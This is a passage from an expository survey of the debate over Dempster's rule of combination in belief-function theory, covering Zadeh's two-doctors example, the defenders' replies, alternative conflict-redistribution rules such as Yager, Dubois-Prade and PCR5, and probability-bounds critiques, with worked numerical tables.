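Zadeh and Ralescu give a quick check by which two sources are not combinable if a focal set of one overlaps none of the other's focal sets. Sources can pass this check and still not be combinable, as an example from Zadeh and Ralescu shows. One source gives 2/3 to a set A and 1/3 to a set B that does not overlap it, and the other gives 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B. In a table of three rows with a column for each source, the first column has A twice and the second has it once, so at least one row must pair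 A with B, which is a contradiction. Dempster's rule would combine these two sources and give 1/2 to each set.

This condition rules out much more than strange cases like the doctors. Two Bayesian mass functions can share a table without contradictions only if every row has the same entry in both columns, so the two distributions must be identical. The condition therefore rules out ordinary Bayesian updating, which combines a prior with rescaled likelihoods. It also rules out combining Betty and Sally when they contradict each other and each is reliable with probability 0.9, since 90% of the rows would need "a limb fell" and 90% would need "no limb fell". In effect, Zadeh and Ralescu accept only pairs of sources whose least possible conflict, in Cattaneo's sense, is zero.

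### Yen's reply

In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), another paper from the 1980s that went online much later, John Yen keeps the tables but changes what they describe. He objects that Zadeh's table leaves out the evidence itself. A mass function describes how things stand given a particular piece of evidence, so it should summarise only the rows to which that evidence applies.

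In Yen's example, a quarter of the employees in the accounting department are men aged 20–22, and the rest are women aged 21–23. This gives a mass function for the accountants' ages and leaves the engineers' ages blank. A second source might describe the employees who work in California. Combining the two describes accountants in California, and only their rows have to be free of contradiction.

On this reading, the two doctors' reports are consistent. Suppose 100 patients show the signs the first doctor saw, of whom 99 have meningitis and one has a tumour, and 100 patients show the signs the second doctor saw, of whom 99 have concussion and one has a tumour. If the same tumour patient is in both groups, a table with one row per patient has 199 rows and no contradictions. The patient in the example showed both sets of signs, and only someone with a tumour can belong to both groups.

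Yen proves that such a table exists whenever at least one focal set of one source overlaps a focal set of the other, which is exactly when Dempster's rule is defined. If there is no overlap, the two pieces of evidence can never occur together, so a report that both have occurred must contain a mistake. The theorem does not show that Dempster's rule picks the right table among the many that fit, which Yen says takes further assumptions, such as conditional independence. The doctors' case needs no further assumption, because in every table that fits, the overlapping patients all have tumours.

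Yen's reading also shows how strong each doctor's claim is. The first doctor's 0 for concussion is correct only if no patient with those signs ever has concussion.

### What a zero means

The defenders' main reply rests on those zeros. The first doctor's mass function gives concussion a plausibility of 0, which rules it out, and the second doctor's rules out meningitis in the same way. If both doctors are right, a tumour is the only remaining diagnosis. The 0.01 matters only because it means neither doctor has ruled out a tumour.

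Bayes' theorem gives the same result. Suppose the three diseases are equally likely at first, and the probabilities of the first doctor's findings under meningitis, tumour and concussion are in the ratio 99 : 1 : 0. For the second doctor's findings, the ratio is 0 : 1 : 99. If the findings are independent given the disease, multiplying the ratios gives 0 : 1 : 0, so the tumour is certain. Anyone who rejects Dempster's rule because of this example would have to reject Bayes' theorem too, or explain why the doctors' numbers are not likelihoods.

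Replacing the zeros with small values changes the result greatly. Suppose the first doctor gives meningitis 0.98 and the other two diseases 0.01 each, and the second gives concussion 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. The products are 0.0098 for meningitis, 0.0001 for tumour and 0.0098 for concussion. They add up to 0.0197, so belief in the tumour is 0.005 and the other two diseases get 0.497 each. K falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9803, but the tumour goes from certain to very unlikely. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller values in place of the zeros, keeping the tumour at 0.01.

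| What each doctor allows for the other's diagnosis | Tumour after combination | Meningitis and concussion, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.497 |
| 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.476 |
| 0.0001 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
| 0.00001 | 0.835 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

This helps both sides. It shows that the certainty comes from the zeros, but also that the result depends on a difference no doctor can judge. The tumour ends up at 0.05 if the zeros become one in a thousand, and at 0.83 if they become one in a hundred thousand. Bayesian calculations are just as sensitive, but this is still a good reason not to write 0 for "very unlikely".

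A further problem arises if the doctors' numbers already take into account how common each disease is. *Why Dempster's Fusion Rule is not a Generalization of Bayes Fusion Rule* finds that the two rules agree only when the masses are Bayesian and the prior is uniform or vacuous. Suppose both doctors started from the same base rates, 0.01 for tumour and 0.495 for each of the other two diseases, and ended with the 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 of the repaired example. Neither found evidence against a tumour, because its probability stayed at 0.01, but each found strong evidence against the other's diagnosis. Bayesian combination counts the shared base rates once and gives the tumour a probability of about 0.20. Dempster's rule gives 0.005 because it counts them twice. Counting them once doesn't change the result in Zadeh's original example, where the zeros make the tumour certain under any prior that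 gives it a nonzero probability.

### Doctors who may be wrong

Real doctors make mistakes, but the original mass functions treat both as fully reliable. Discounting, which Shafer introduced in his 1976 book, allows for error. If a source is reliable with probability r, discounting multiplies each of its masses by r and adds the remaining 1 − r to the mass on the whole frame. With r = 0.9, the first doctor's masses become 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on tumour and 0.1 on the frame, and the second doctor's change in the same way.

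| | m2({tumour}) = 0.009 | m2({concussion}) = 0.891 | m2(Θ) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1({meningitis}) = 0.891 | ∅: 0.008019 | ∅: 0.793881 | {meningitis}: 0.0891 |
| m1({tumour}) = 0.009 | {tumour}: 0.000081 | ∅: 0.008019 | {tumour}: 0.0009 |
| m1(Θ) = 0.1 | {tumour}: 0.0009 | {concussion}: 0.0891 | Θ: 0.01 |

The surviving products add up to 0.190081. Dividing each by this total gives a mass of 0.469 to meningitis, 0.469 to concussion, 0.010 to the tumour and 0.053 to the whole frame. This is close to the result for Betty and Sally when they contradicted each other, because the doctors are now two unreliable witnesses who disagree.

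Discounting always lowers the conflict. Mass on the whole frame conflicts with nothing, and each conflicting product of masses is multiplied by the reliabilities r1 and r2, so the new K is the old K times r1 times r2. Here that is 0.9999 × 0.81, or about 0.81. If either reliability is below 1, the new K is also below 1, so the rule always gives an answer.

The tumour receives little mass unless the doctors' reliability is nearly perfect. It gets 0.007 at r = 0.5 and 0.015 at r = 0.99, while the mass left on the whole frame falls from 0.333 to 0.005. The paradox returns at r = 0.9999, where the tumour gets 0.34. The discounting has to come before the combination. Discounting the combined result instead would leave 0.9 on the tumour, because the combination has already eliminated the diagnosis each doctor favoured.

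Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the strange result came from Zadeh's model of the situation, not from the rule. Remodelling changes the question each doctor answers, rather than the numbers, as discounting does. One version treats the first doctor's diagnosis, the second doctor's diagnosis and the patient's disease as three separate variables. The first doctor chose between meningitis and tumour, and the second between concussion and tumour. The only assumption linking the variables is that the patient has what at least one of the doctors diagnosed.

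Applying Dempster's rule to this network produces no conflict. The rule assigns 0.9801 to the set {meningitis, concussion}, 0.0099 to {meningitis, tumour}, 0.0099 to {concussion, tumour} and 0.0001 to the tumour alone. The plausibility of the tumour is therefore about 0.02, against 0.99 for each of the other diseases. This is a reasonable summary when one of the two doctors must be wrong, but the network works less well when they agree. If both give meningitis 0.99 and tumour 0.01, the belief in meningitis is 0.9801, so a second opinion that confirms the first lowers the belief from 0.99.

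Another remodelling allows a patient to have two of the diseases at once. "Meningitis" and "concussion" then no longer contradict each other, and K drops to 0. The combination gives 0.9801 to "meningitis and concussion together" and a belief of about 0.02 to "a tumour, with or without something else". Whether that is sensible depends on medicine, and Zadeh's example gives no further information about the patient. Denœux likewise traces many of the rule's supposed failures to incorrect or incomplete models.

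### A second source that changes nothing

Many engineers have accepted the compromise that the replies so far suggest, which is to treat Dempster's rule as safe as long as K is low. *On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a 2012 critique, reports that since the mid-1990s many people who apply belief functions have found the rule troublesome, especially when the sources strongly conflict. Albena Tchamova, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, and Jean Dezert, of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, think this compromise misses the real fault. In *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, they describe an example in which the sources can conflict to any degree.

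The frame is {a, b, c}. The first source gives mass p to {a} and 1 − p to {a, b}. The second gives s to {c} and divides the rest between {a, b} and the whole frame in any proportion. Neither of the first source's focal sets contains c, so the conflict K equals s. The remaining products are p(1 − s) on {a} and (1 − p)(1 − s) on {a, b}. Dividing by 1 − s gives p and 1 − p, the first source's original masses, so the second source has no effect on the result even though it is informative.

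Tchamova and Dezert call this the dictatorial power of one source and object that it breaks the assumption that both sources are equally reliable. They also give the defenders' answer, which is that the first source has ruled out c, leaving only a and b. The second source's remaining mass lies on {a, b} or on the whole frame, and neither favours a over b. Its mass function is therefore vacuous once c is excluded, so combining with it should change nothing.

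They reject this answer as fallacious. In their view, the first source excludes c based only on partial knowledge, but the rule makes that exclusion final. No later evidence can bring c back, however many sources support it.

The last point is correct, and it also holds in Bayesian reasoning, where a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the data. The complaint about unequal treatment is weaker. The rule treats the two sources symmetrically, and their effects differ because the first excluded an answer and the second excluded none. If the first source's exclusion of c is only provisional, its mass function should assign some mass to a set that contains c. The table shows the result when both sources are equally but imperfectly reliable, with p = 0.6.

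| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Second source | {a, b}: 0.5, {c}: 0.1, Θ: 0.4 | {a, b}: 0.1, {c}: 0.8, Θ: 0.1 |
| K | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Combined masses | {a}: 0.6, {a, b}: 0.4 | {a}: 0.6, {a, b}: 0.4 |
| Combined masses, both sources discounted to 0.9 | {a}: 0.535, {a, b}: 0.405, {c}: 0.010, Θ: 0.050 | {a}: 0.430, {a, b}: 0.312, {c}: 0.205, Θ: 0.054 |

With reliability at 0.9, the second source affects the result, and it does so more when it supports c more strongly. So this example has the same cause as Zadeh's, but it also shows, as Zadeh's could not, that a low K does not mean the inputs are safe to combine.

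Dezert and Smarandache also point out, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, that with Bayesian sources the rule is undefined whenever every answer has a zero from at least one source, even if no source is certain of any one answer. Suppose three experts each exclude a different one of three answers and split their mass equally between the other two. The first two experts together make the third answer certain, and the third expert excludes it. A defender of the rule would take this as proof that at least one expert was wrong, but an engineer who needs a result still has none.

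### The Z-box

John Lemmer proposed an experimental protocol for testing the theory as early as 1985, in *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. According to Tchamova and Dezert, his analysis found a contradiction in the theory. Dezert, Tchamova and Han recreated the two-doctors example with an electrical circuit in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*.

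The box has a 6-volt battery, three white LEDs representing the three diseases, and two sub-circuits representing the doctors. Each sub-circuit has its own switch, plus three adjustable resistors and three more switches that set how much current it sends through each LED. The question is which LED shines brightest. The experimenters used 0.9 and 0.1 in place of Zadeh's 0.99 and 0.01, and calculated the masses by dividing each current by the total.

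| | LED A | LED B | LED C | Masses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-circuit alone | 32.5 mA | 0 mA | 3.6 mA | 0.9, 0, 0.1 |
| Second sub-circuit alone | 0 mA | 32.5 mA | 3.6 mA | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Both together | 32.5 mA | 32.5 mA | 6.9 mA | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |

Dempster's rule gives C a mass of 1, and LED C is the dimmest of the three. Dezert and colleagues conclude that the rule contradicts how nature combines the two sources. They obtained the combined currents from a circuit simulator, MicroSim, but the simulation is not the weak point in their argument, since a real circuit should behave similarly.

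The weak point is the assumption that the box meets the rule's conditions. The rule combines two pieces of evidence about one fixed question. In the box, the first sub-circuit's currents describe a state in which only that sub-circuit is on, the second's describe a different state, and the combined currents belong to a third. Each set of readings is correct about its own state, but neither is evidence about the third state in the way that a witness's report is evidence about a car.

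The masses are also shares of current, not degrees of support. With only the first sub-circuit on, LED A has a mass of 0.9 but is certainly the brightest, since it is nine times as bright as LED C. When both sub-circuits are on, A and B tie for brightest, so the frame breaks the theory's first requirement, that exactly one of its answers be correct. If we read the first sub-circuit's 0 on B as a claim about the final state, the claim is false, because B ends up carrying 32.5 mA.

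Dezert and colleagues note that the result matches the average of the two mass functions. This happens because currents that flow into the same LED add, apart from small electrical effects, and dividing the summed currents by their total gives an average. The experiment therefore shows that averaging is right for quantities that add, such as current. Averaging would also be right if the doctors' numbers were the shares of each disease among the patients of two equally large clinics, and we wanted the shares for both clinics together. Which arithmetic is correct depends on what the masses mean, and the ONERA experiment does not address that question.

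A test that met the rule's assumptions would use Shafer's coded messages. Its frequencies would match Dempster's rule because the test would follow the same steps as the rule's derivation. Either kind of experiment can show whether a situation resembles the one the rule was made for, but neither can show that the rule is right or wrong in general.

### What remains in dispute

If the zeros are taken literally, the tumour is the only diagnosis left, and both Bayes' theorem and Dempster's rule give that answer. Defenders and critics agree that no doctor should be taken to mean the zeros literally, but they disagree about who should make the correction. Defenders want the analyst to state, before combining, how far each source can be trusted and what each zero stands for. This gives critics a condition that anyone can check in advance, namely whether a source gives any answer a plausibility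 of 0.

The replies to Zadeh do not answer his complaint about the final number. After normalisation, a tumour to which both doctors gave little belief can end up with the same belief as one that both diagnosed with confidence. Reporting K beside the result helps, but K is a crude warning. It is 0.98 in the repaired version of the doctors' example, where the answer is sensible, and it can be arbitrarily low in Tchamova and Dezert's example.

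Prior judgements of reliability are also hard to get. An analyst with two doctors can telephone them and ask whether the first really meant to exclude concussion. An engineer who combines readings from dozens of automatic sensors cannot do this, and a classifier that outputs 0 may only have rounded a small value down. The case for another rule in such systems is practical, because it would handle the conflict after the multiplication, when the conflict is already apparent.

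## The case for other rules: where the conflicting mass should go

Critics who want to replace Dempster's rule start from the meaning of K. If the two doctors are independent and their mass functions describe them correctly, the model gives a probability of K = 0.9999 that their diagnoses conflict. Shafer's derivation conditions on there being no conflict, so the whole conclusion depends on an event to which the model gave 1 chance in 10,000. A statistician who saw this would suspect the model before accepting the conclusion. Dividing by 1 − K hides the reason for suspicion, as Zadeh complained.

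Florea, Dezert and colleagues, in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, add that discounting is often impossible in practice, because nobody can measure an expert's reliability on a problem that has never come up before. In a military system that combines reports in real time, nobody can tell beforehand whether the reports will conflict. Florea and colleagues therefore recommend using a rule other than Dempster's from the start.

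Most of the replacements still multiply masses and take intersections as Dempster's rule does. Write m∩(A) for the total of the products m1(B) · m2(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A, before any division. A formula that Toshiyuki Inagaki published in 1991 covers many of the rules:

m(A) = m∩(A) + w(A) · K

The weights w(A) add up to 1 over the nonempty sets. Dempster's rule uses w(A) = m∩(A) / (1 − K), so each set receives conflicting mass in proportion to the mass it already has. In the doctors' case only the tumour has any mass, so it receives all 0.9999 of the conflicting mass. The other rules use different weights.

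### Moving the conflict to larger sets

Ronald Yager, a specialist in fuzzy logic, proposed in the 1980s to move all the conflict to the whole frame:

m(A) = m∩(A), for every nonempty A other than Θ

m(Θ) = m∩(Θ) + K

Yager's rule assumes that a contradiction makes the conflicting part of the evidence worthless, so it counts that part as ignorance. In the example of the two doctors, the tumour gets a mass of 0.0001 and the frame gets 0.9999. This avoids the false certainty, but it also discards the doctors' agreement that a tumour is very unlikely, because the tumour's plausibility after combination is 1.

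Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, two French researchers, proposed a less drastic rule in 1988. They assume that both sources are right when their reports are compatible, and that at least one is right when the reports clash. If one source supports B and the other supports C, and B and C have no common element, the truth must then lie in B ∪ C:

m(A) = m∩(A) + Σ m1(B) · m2(C), over pairs with B ∩ C = ∅ and B ∪ C = A

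The conflict between meningitis and concussion puts 0.9801 on the set {meningitis, concussion}. The conflicts with tumour put 0.0099 each on {meningitis, tumour} and {concussion, tumour}. Tumour alone keeps 0.0001 and has a plausibility of about 0.02, so the result preserves both the doctors' disagreement and their shared doubt about a tumour.

The disjunctive rule uses the union for every pair, whether or not the sets clash:

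m(A) = Σ m1(B) · m2(C), over pairs with B ∪ C = A

Smarandache and Dezert, in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, recommend the disjunctive rule when one of the sources may be mistaken and nobody knows which. In the doctors example, it gives the same result as Dubois and Prade's rule because all the focal sets are single elements. The two rules differ when the sources partly agree. In the running example, where one source supports a and {a, b} and the other supports b, Dubois and Prade's rule gives 0.30 to {a}, 0.20 to {b}, 0.38 to {a, b} and 0.12 to the frame. The disjunctive rule gives 0.32 to {a, b}, 0.68 to the frame and nothing to any single element.

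### Averaging and proportional redistribution

Catherine Murphy's proposal of 2000 changes the inputs before any multiplication. It replaces both mass functions with their average:

m(A) = [m1(A) + m2(A)] / 2

The average treats the sources as equally credible, and no single source can rule out an answer. In the example of the two doctors, it gives 0.495 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.01 to the tumour. Averaging alone never strengthens a belief that several sources share, so Murphy then combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule, once for every source after the first. For two doctors, that is one combination, which gives 0.4999 to each of the favoured diagnoses and 0.0002 to the tumour.

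Proportional conflict redistribution returns each clash to the sets that caused it. Florentin Smarandache, a mathematician at the University of New Mexico, and Jean Dezert developed five versions, of which the fifth, PCR5, is the most refined. If the first source supports A and the second supports B, and these have no common element, PCR5 divides the product m1(A) · m2(B) between A and B in the ratio m1(A) : m2(B). In full,

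m(A) = m∩(A) + Σ [ m1(A)² · m2(B) / (m1(A) + m2(B)) + m2(A)² · m1(B) / (m2(A) + m1(B)) ]

where the sum runs over all nonempty sets B that do not overlap A, and any fraction with a zero denominator drops out.

In the doctors' case, PCR5 splits the 0.9801 conflict between meningitis and concussion equally, giving each 0.49005. Each conflict with the tumour has a mass of 0.0099, which PCR5 splits 99 to 1, so the tumour gains only 0.000099 from each. The final masses are 0.49985 for meningitis, 0.49985 for concussion and 0.0003 for the tumour. PCR5 is based on the assumption that only the sets involved in a conflict should receive its mass, in proportion to how strongly the sources backed them.

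| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | Θ: 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | {meningitis, concussion}: 0.9801; each pair with tumour: 0.0099 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | same as Dubois and Prade |
| Average only | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | none |
| Murphy (average, then Dempster) | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | none |
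| PCR5 | 0.49985 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | none |

PCR5 is also stable where Dempster's rule is not, which is a strong point in its favour. When each doctor gives 0.01 instead of 0 to the other's diagnosis, the mass on the tumour falls from 1 to 0.005 under Dempster's rule, but changes only from 0.0003 to 0.0004 under PCR5.

Tchamova and Dezert propose PCR5 to fix their own example, where the second source has no effect on the result of Dempster's rule, which gives c no mass with either the low-conflict or the high-conflict inputs used earlier. PCR5 gives c 0.017 when the second source puts 0.1 on it, and 0.488 when that source puts 0.8 on it.

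But this stability is a fault when the zeros are genuine. In Yen's reading of the doctors' example, the patient certainly has a tumour, yet PCR5 gives tumour a mass of only 0.0003 and Yager's rule gives it a belief of 0.0001.

### When the order of reports matters

Suppose that a third doctor agrees exactly with the first, giving meningitis 0.99 and the tumour 0.01. If an analyst combines reports as they arrive, the result under Yager's rule depends on their order. Combining the first two doctors' reports leaves almost all the mass on the frame, so adding the third doctor's report gives meningitis 0.990. If the first and third reports are combined first, meningitis gets 0.980, but adding the second doctor's report turns all of that mass into conflict, which leaves meningitis with 0 and the frame with 0.980.

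| Rule, applied pair by pair | Belief in meningitis: first and second doctors, then third | Belief in meningitis: first and third doctors, then second |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 |
| Yager | 0.990 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.980 | 0 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 |
| Average only | 0.743 | 0.495 |
| PCR5 | 0.829 | 0.507 |

Only Dempster's rule and the disjunctive rule are associative here, but neither gives meningitis any belief. With the other four rules, the answer depends on which report is combined last. That is hard to defend when the three reports concern one patient on one day.

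The usual fix for a non-associative rule is to keep the original information and redo the combination whenever a new report arrives. Smarandache and Dezert call a rule quasi-associative if it can work from a stored result of the multiplication step, and they include Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule and the PCR rules. Yager's rule needs only the stored masses m∩ and the total K. Dubois and Prade's rule and PCR5 also need a record of which sets conflicted. That record grows with each report, so the system loses the efficiency that makes an associative rule attractive.

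Smarandache and Dezert regard associativity as useful but not crucial, because the best result requires processing all the reports together. Murphy's procedure, for instance, averages the three doctors' reports and then combines the average with itself twice. This gives meningitis 0.889 and concussion 0.111, a reasonable summary of a two-to-one vote. But order dependence can do harm when a system combines reports one at a time. *On Kenn's Rule of Combination Applied to Breast Cancer Precision Therapy* (Dezert and Tchamova, 2023) gives a simple counterexample showing that a new rule for choosing cancer treatment is not associative. The method combined its evidence in an arbitrary order, so its recommendations depended on that order.

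### Ignorance, specificity and Bayes

A vacuous report, which puts all its mass on the whole frame, should change nothing when combined with another report. Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule and PCR5 all meet this requirement, because the whole frame conflicts with no other set. The disjunctive rule fails it completely, because the union of any set with the whole frame is the whole frame, so combining with one ignorant source loses everything the other sources reported. Averaging fails less severely. Averaging Betty's 0.9 with a vacuous report lowers the belief that a limb fell to 0.45, although the vacuous report contains no reason to doubt her.

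Rules that move conflict to larger sets also lose specificity as sources accumulate. Suppose ten independent witnesses are each 0.9 reliable, and nine report that a limb fell while one denies it. Dempster's rule makes the belief that a limb fell almost 1. Yager's rule, applied to all ten reports together, gives it 0.1 and puts 0.9 on the frame, because the denial contradicts the other nine reports. If the analyst instead applies Yager's rule one report at a time, starting with the denial, the belief ends above 0.999.

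PCR5 has the opposite tendency. When Betty and Sally are both 0.9 reliable and contradict each other, Dempster's rule leaves 0.053 uncommitted, while PCR5 leaves 0.01 and gives 0.495 to each side. Florea and colleagues consider this an improvement, arguing that the whole frame was not involved in the conflict and should receive none of its mass. The witness model gives a reason to disagree, because conditioning on the contradiction raises the probability that neither woman is reliable from 0.01 to 0.053.

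PCR5's division of the conflicting mass is also hard to derive from the witnesses' reliabilities. If Betty's reliability is 0.9 and Sally's is 0.6, the probability that only Betty is reliable is 0.36 and the probability that only Sally is reliable is 0.06, a ratio of 6 to 1. PCR5 instead divides the conflicting mass of 0.54 in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, or 3 to 2. The resulting belief that a limb fell is 0.684, compared with 0.783 under Dempster's rule.

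None of the replacements reproduces Bayes' theorem. Suppose two answers start out equally probable, and the data are four times as likely under one as under the other. Bayes' theorem and Dempster's rule both give the favoured answer 0.8. PCR5 gives it about 0.72, plain averaging gives it 0.65, and Yager's rule gives it 0.4 and leaves 0.5 on the frame. Anyone who adopts one of these rules therefore needs a separate rule for ordinary statistical updating, or a way to tell which reports count as priors and likelihoods.

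### Are the alternatives really Dempster's rule in disguise?

In *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?*, Haenni (2002) responded to a general scheme for redistributing conflict that Eric Lefèvre and colleagues had published in the same journal. Haenni argued that a new rule usually amounts to Dempster's rule applied to a different model of the sources, so the analyst should keep Dempster's rule and write the changed assumptions into the model, where others can examine them.

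Dubois and Prade's result for the doctors fits this description. Its masses are the same as those Dempster's rule produced in Haenni's 2005 network. In general, the disjunctive rule corresponds to the single assumption that at least one source is reliable, with nothing known about which. An analyst can state this assumption before hearing any report.

Dempster's rule can also reproduce the result of Yager's rule, though less naturally. With Betty at 0.9 and Sally at 0.6, and contradictory reports, Yager's rule gives 0.36 to "a limb fell", 0.06 to "no limb fell" and 0.58 to the frame. Dempster's rule gives the same masses if we first lower Betty's reliability to 0.383 and Sally's to 0.094. This supports Haenni, but nobody could have chosen those reliabilities in advance, because they depend on the two reports contradicting each other. If Sally had agreed with Betty, the two rules would have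 given the same result with the original reliabilities.

Critics answer that this defence makes the rule impossible to refute. According to Florea and colleagues, defenders of Dempster's rule avoid Zadeh's problem by changing it, for more or less good reasons, and leave the numerical problem unsolved. They add that the rule's conditions, including independent sources and a complete frame, are too hard to satisfy in practice.

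Defenders of Dempster's rule are right that an alternative rule carries an assumption about the sources, and that using the rule without stating the assumption doesn't make it true. PCR5 assumes that conflicts resolve in proportion to the masses, and its advocates defend this as fair without describing sources for which it would be correct. Smarandache and Dezert concede that "any fusion combination rule is at some degree ad-hoc". But the critics are right that defenders of Dempster's rule also need some way to choose a model when nothing is known about the sources except their reports.

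*A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*, by Pichon, Destercke and Burger, proposes such a method. It describes each source by whether it is relevant and whether it is truthful, and derives the combination from an explicit assumption about these states. It judges an assumption partly by its consistency, the highest plausibility that any single answer retains before normalisation. Assuming that both doctors are right gives a consistency of 0.0001, and assuming that at least one is right gives 0.99. The weaker assumption removes the contradiction but leaves a vaguer result, so the method looks for an assumption that balances consistency and specificity.

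Some useful assumptions lie between full trust and none. In one of their examples, a source reports on a quantity with five ordered values, and puts 0.3 on {1, 2}, 0.4 on {3} and 0.3 on {4, 5}. Taken literally, the report gives no value a plausibility above 0.4. If the source may be off by one step, each set grows to include its neighbours, so all three sets contain 3 and the plausibility of 3 becomes 1. This resolves the inconsistency without dismissing the source. It is close to what Haenni asked for, although the analyst still uses the conflict to choose the model.

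### Matching the rule to the situation

For each of about a dozen rules, *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) constructs a situation that generates two reports and a yes/no outcome, derives the correct probability, and checks it against at least 100,000 simulated rounds. Averaging is right when the reports answer different readings of an ambiguous question. If a claim has probability 0.3 for Cambridge in England and 0.8 for Cambridge in Massachusetts, and both readings are equally likely, the answer is 0.55. When two reports of 0.8 come from independent evidence about the same question and both start from a prior of 1/2, the right answer is 0.94. Dempster's rule gives this figure with Bayesian masses, because it multiplies and rescales them.

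They also measure the loss from choosing the wrong rule by using each rule's probabilities to place bets at even odds. The score is the average growth of the bettor's wealth per round in bits, where one bit is a doubling. With independent evidence, multiplying gains 0.415 and averaging gains 0.326. With ambiguous questions, averaging gains 0.060 and multiplying loses 0.025. Neither rule is safe as a default, and the analyst could not tell from the size of K which situation applies.

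For sources that contradict each other, the simulation follows the witness model, discarding and redrawing any round in which both sources have decisive evidence. When one source has decisive evidence for the claim with probability 0.8 and the other has decisive evidence against it with probability 0.3, the claim is decisively supported in 73.59% of the remaining rounds. Dempster's rule predicts 73.68%.

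Another situation from Tammet and colleagues has two independent searches, one for passages that support a claim and one for passages that contradict it. Both can succeed, because a library may hold passages on both sides. With the same 0.8 and 0.3, the supporting search alone succeeds in 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the rounds. Tammet and colleagues do not discuss Yager's rule, but it would give the claim this same mass of 0.56, and the 0.24 that it moves to the frame is the share of rounds in which both searches succeed. So Yager's rule gives the correct frequency with which the evidence points only one way. This differs from the probability that the claim is true, and a bettor who treats it as that probability can lose money.

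The simulations cover two sources and yes/no questions, where Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same result as Yager's when the sources contradict each other. They include no situation that fits PCR5. One could be built in which a referee settles each conflict by choosing a side at random, in proportion to the masses, but real evidence seldom works that way.

Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, defend Dempster's rule with a new proof that it is inherently probabilistic and extends Bayes' rule. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure*, propose an alternative because Dempster's rule has trouble with severe conflict and with sources that share evidence. They convert each mass function into a set of values between 0 and 1 that can vary more freely than masses can, combine these values with an operation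 the user chooses, and convert the result back. A suitable choice makes the new rule associative, and if the operation takes minimums or maximums, combining a mass function with itself leaves it unchanged.

Their example uses two probability distributions over three answers, (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) and (0.10, 0.65, 0.25). Under Dempster's rule, the conflict is 0.7125 and the result is (0.19, 0.68, 0.13). The new rule, which uses minimums, leaves 0.25 on the empty set and gives the three answers 0.10, 0.475 and 0.175. It has the algebraic properties that Yager's rule and PCR5 lack, and it produces less conflict than Dempster's rule, but the user must still decide which operation suits the sources.

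Conflict also arises when a language model answers from retrieved documents that disagree. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) moves an adjustable share of the conflict between documents to the whole frame, so that the system can report a disagreement or decline to answer. Yager's full transfer is one setting. On ambiguous questions, the system gave unsupported answers in an estimated 34.8% of cases, compared with 45.3% for an earlier system, though the two differ in more than their combination rule.

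Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, test a rule that relies on a term like Dubois and Prade's when conflict is high and on a weighted consensus when it is low. On 16 datasets, with decision trees as the sources, it ranked ahead of eight other belief-function methods on average. The weights come from each source's record of past errors in similar cases. Removing them lowered a standard measure of how well the system separates the classes by 5.03%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. Where such records exist, an analyst can estimate how far to trust each source before combining their evidence, as the defenders of Dempster's rule recommend.

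## The case from probability: belief functions as bounds

Critics such as Yager and Dezert keep mass functions but change where the conflicting mass goes. Other critics start from probability theory and ask what Bel(A) measures. The most obvious answer is the probability-bounds reading, on which Bel(A) and Pl(A) are the lowest and highest values that an unknown probability of A could have. If this reading is right, belief functions should be able to express the bounds people actually have, and new evidence should change belief functions as it changes those bounds. These critics argue that neither is the case.

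The reading of belief functions as probability bounds starts from a sound theorem. An analyst can turn any mass function into a probability distribution by dividing the mass of each focal set among its elements. In the murder case, different ways of dividing the 0.8 on {Peter, John} and the 0.2 on the whole frame give Mary a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and those limits are her belief and plausibility. Fagin and Halpern state the general result in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013, dating from 1990). Call a distribution compatible with Bel if it gives every set at least as much probability as Bel does. Then Bel(A) is the smallest probability that any compatible distribution gives A, and Pl(A) is the largest.

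Some theories start from sets of probability distributions or from bounds on probabilities. According to Shafer, the philosopher Isaac Levi interprets a set of distributions as indecision among several commitments to bet. The statistician Peter Walley interprets a lower bound on the probability of A as the highest price someone would pay for a ticket worth one unit if A is true, and the person may ask a higher price to sell it. The philosopher Henry Kyburg interpreted belief functions themselves as bounds.

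Shafer says that he chose the name "belief function" to forestall this reading. He doubts that there is a probability that a limb fell, so he does not treat his belief of 0.9 after Betty's report as a lower bound on one. The compatible distributions still exist mathematically, but he sees no meaning in them. He also finds Walley's betting prices incomplete as a theory of evidence, because they leave open what evidence would justify them.

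### Bounds that no belief function gives

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to bring probability into artificial intelligence, gives an example in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) that he credits to Norman Dalkey. In it, exactly one of three events will happen, and each has a probability of at most 1/2. The lower and upper bounds on each event's probability are then 0 and 1/2, but no belief function has Bel = 0 and Pl = 1/2 for all three.

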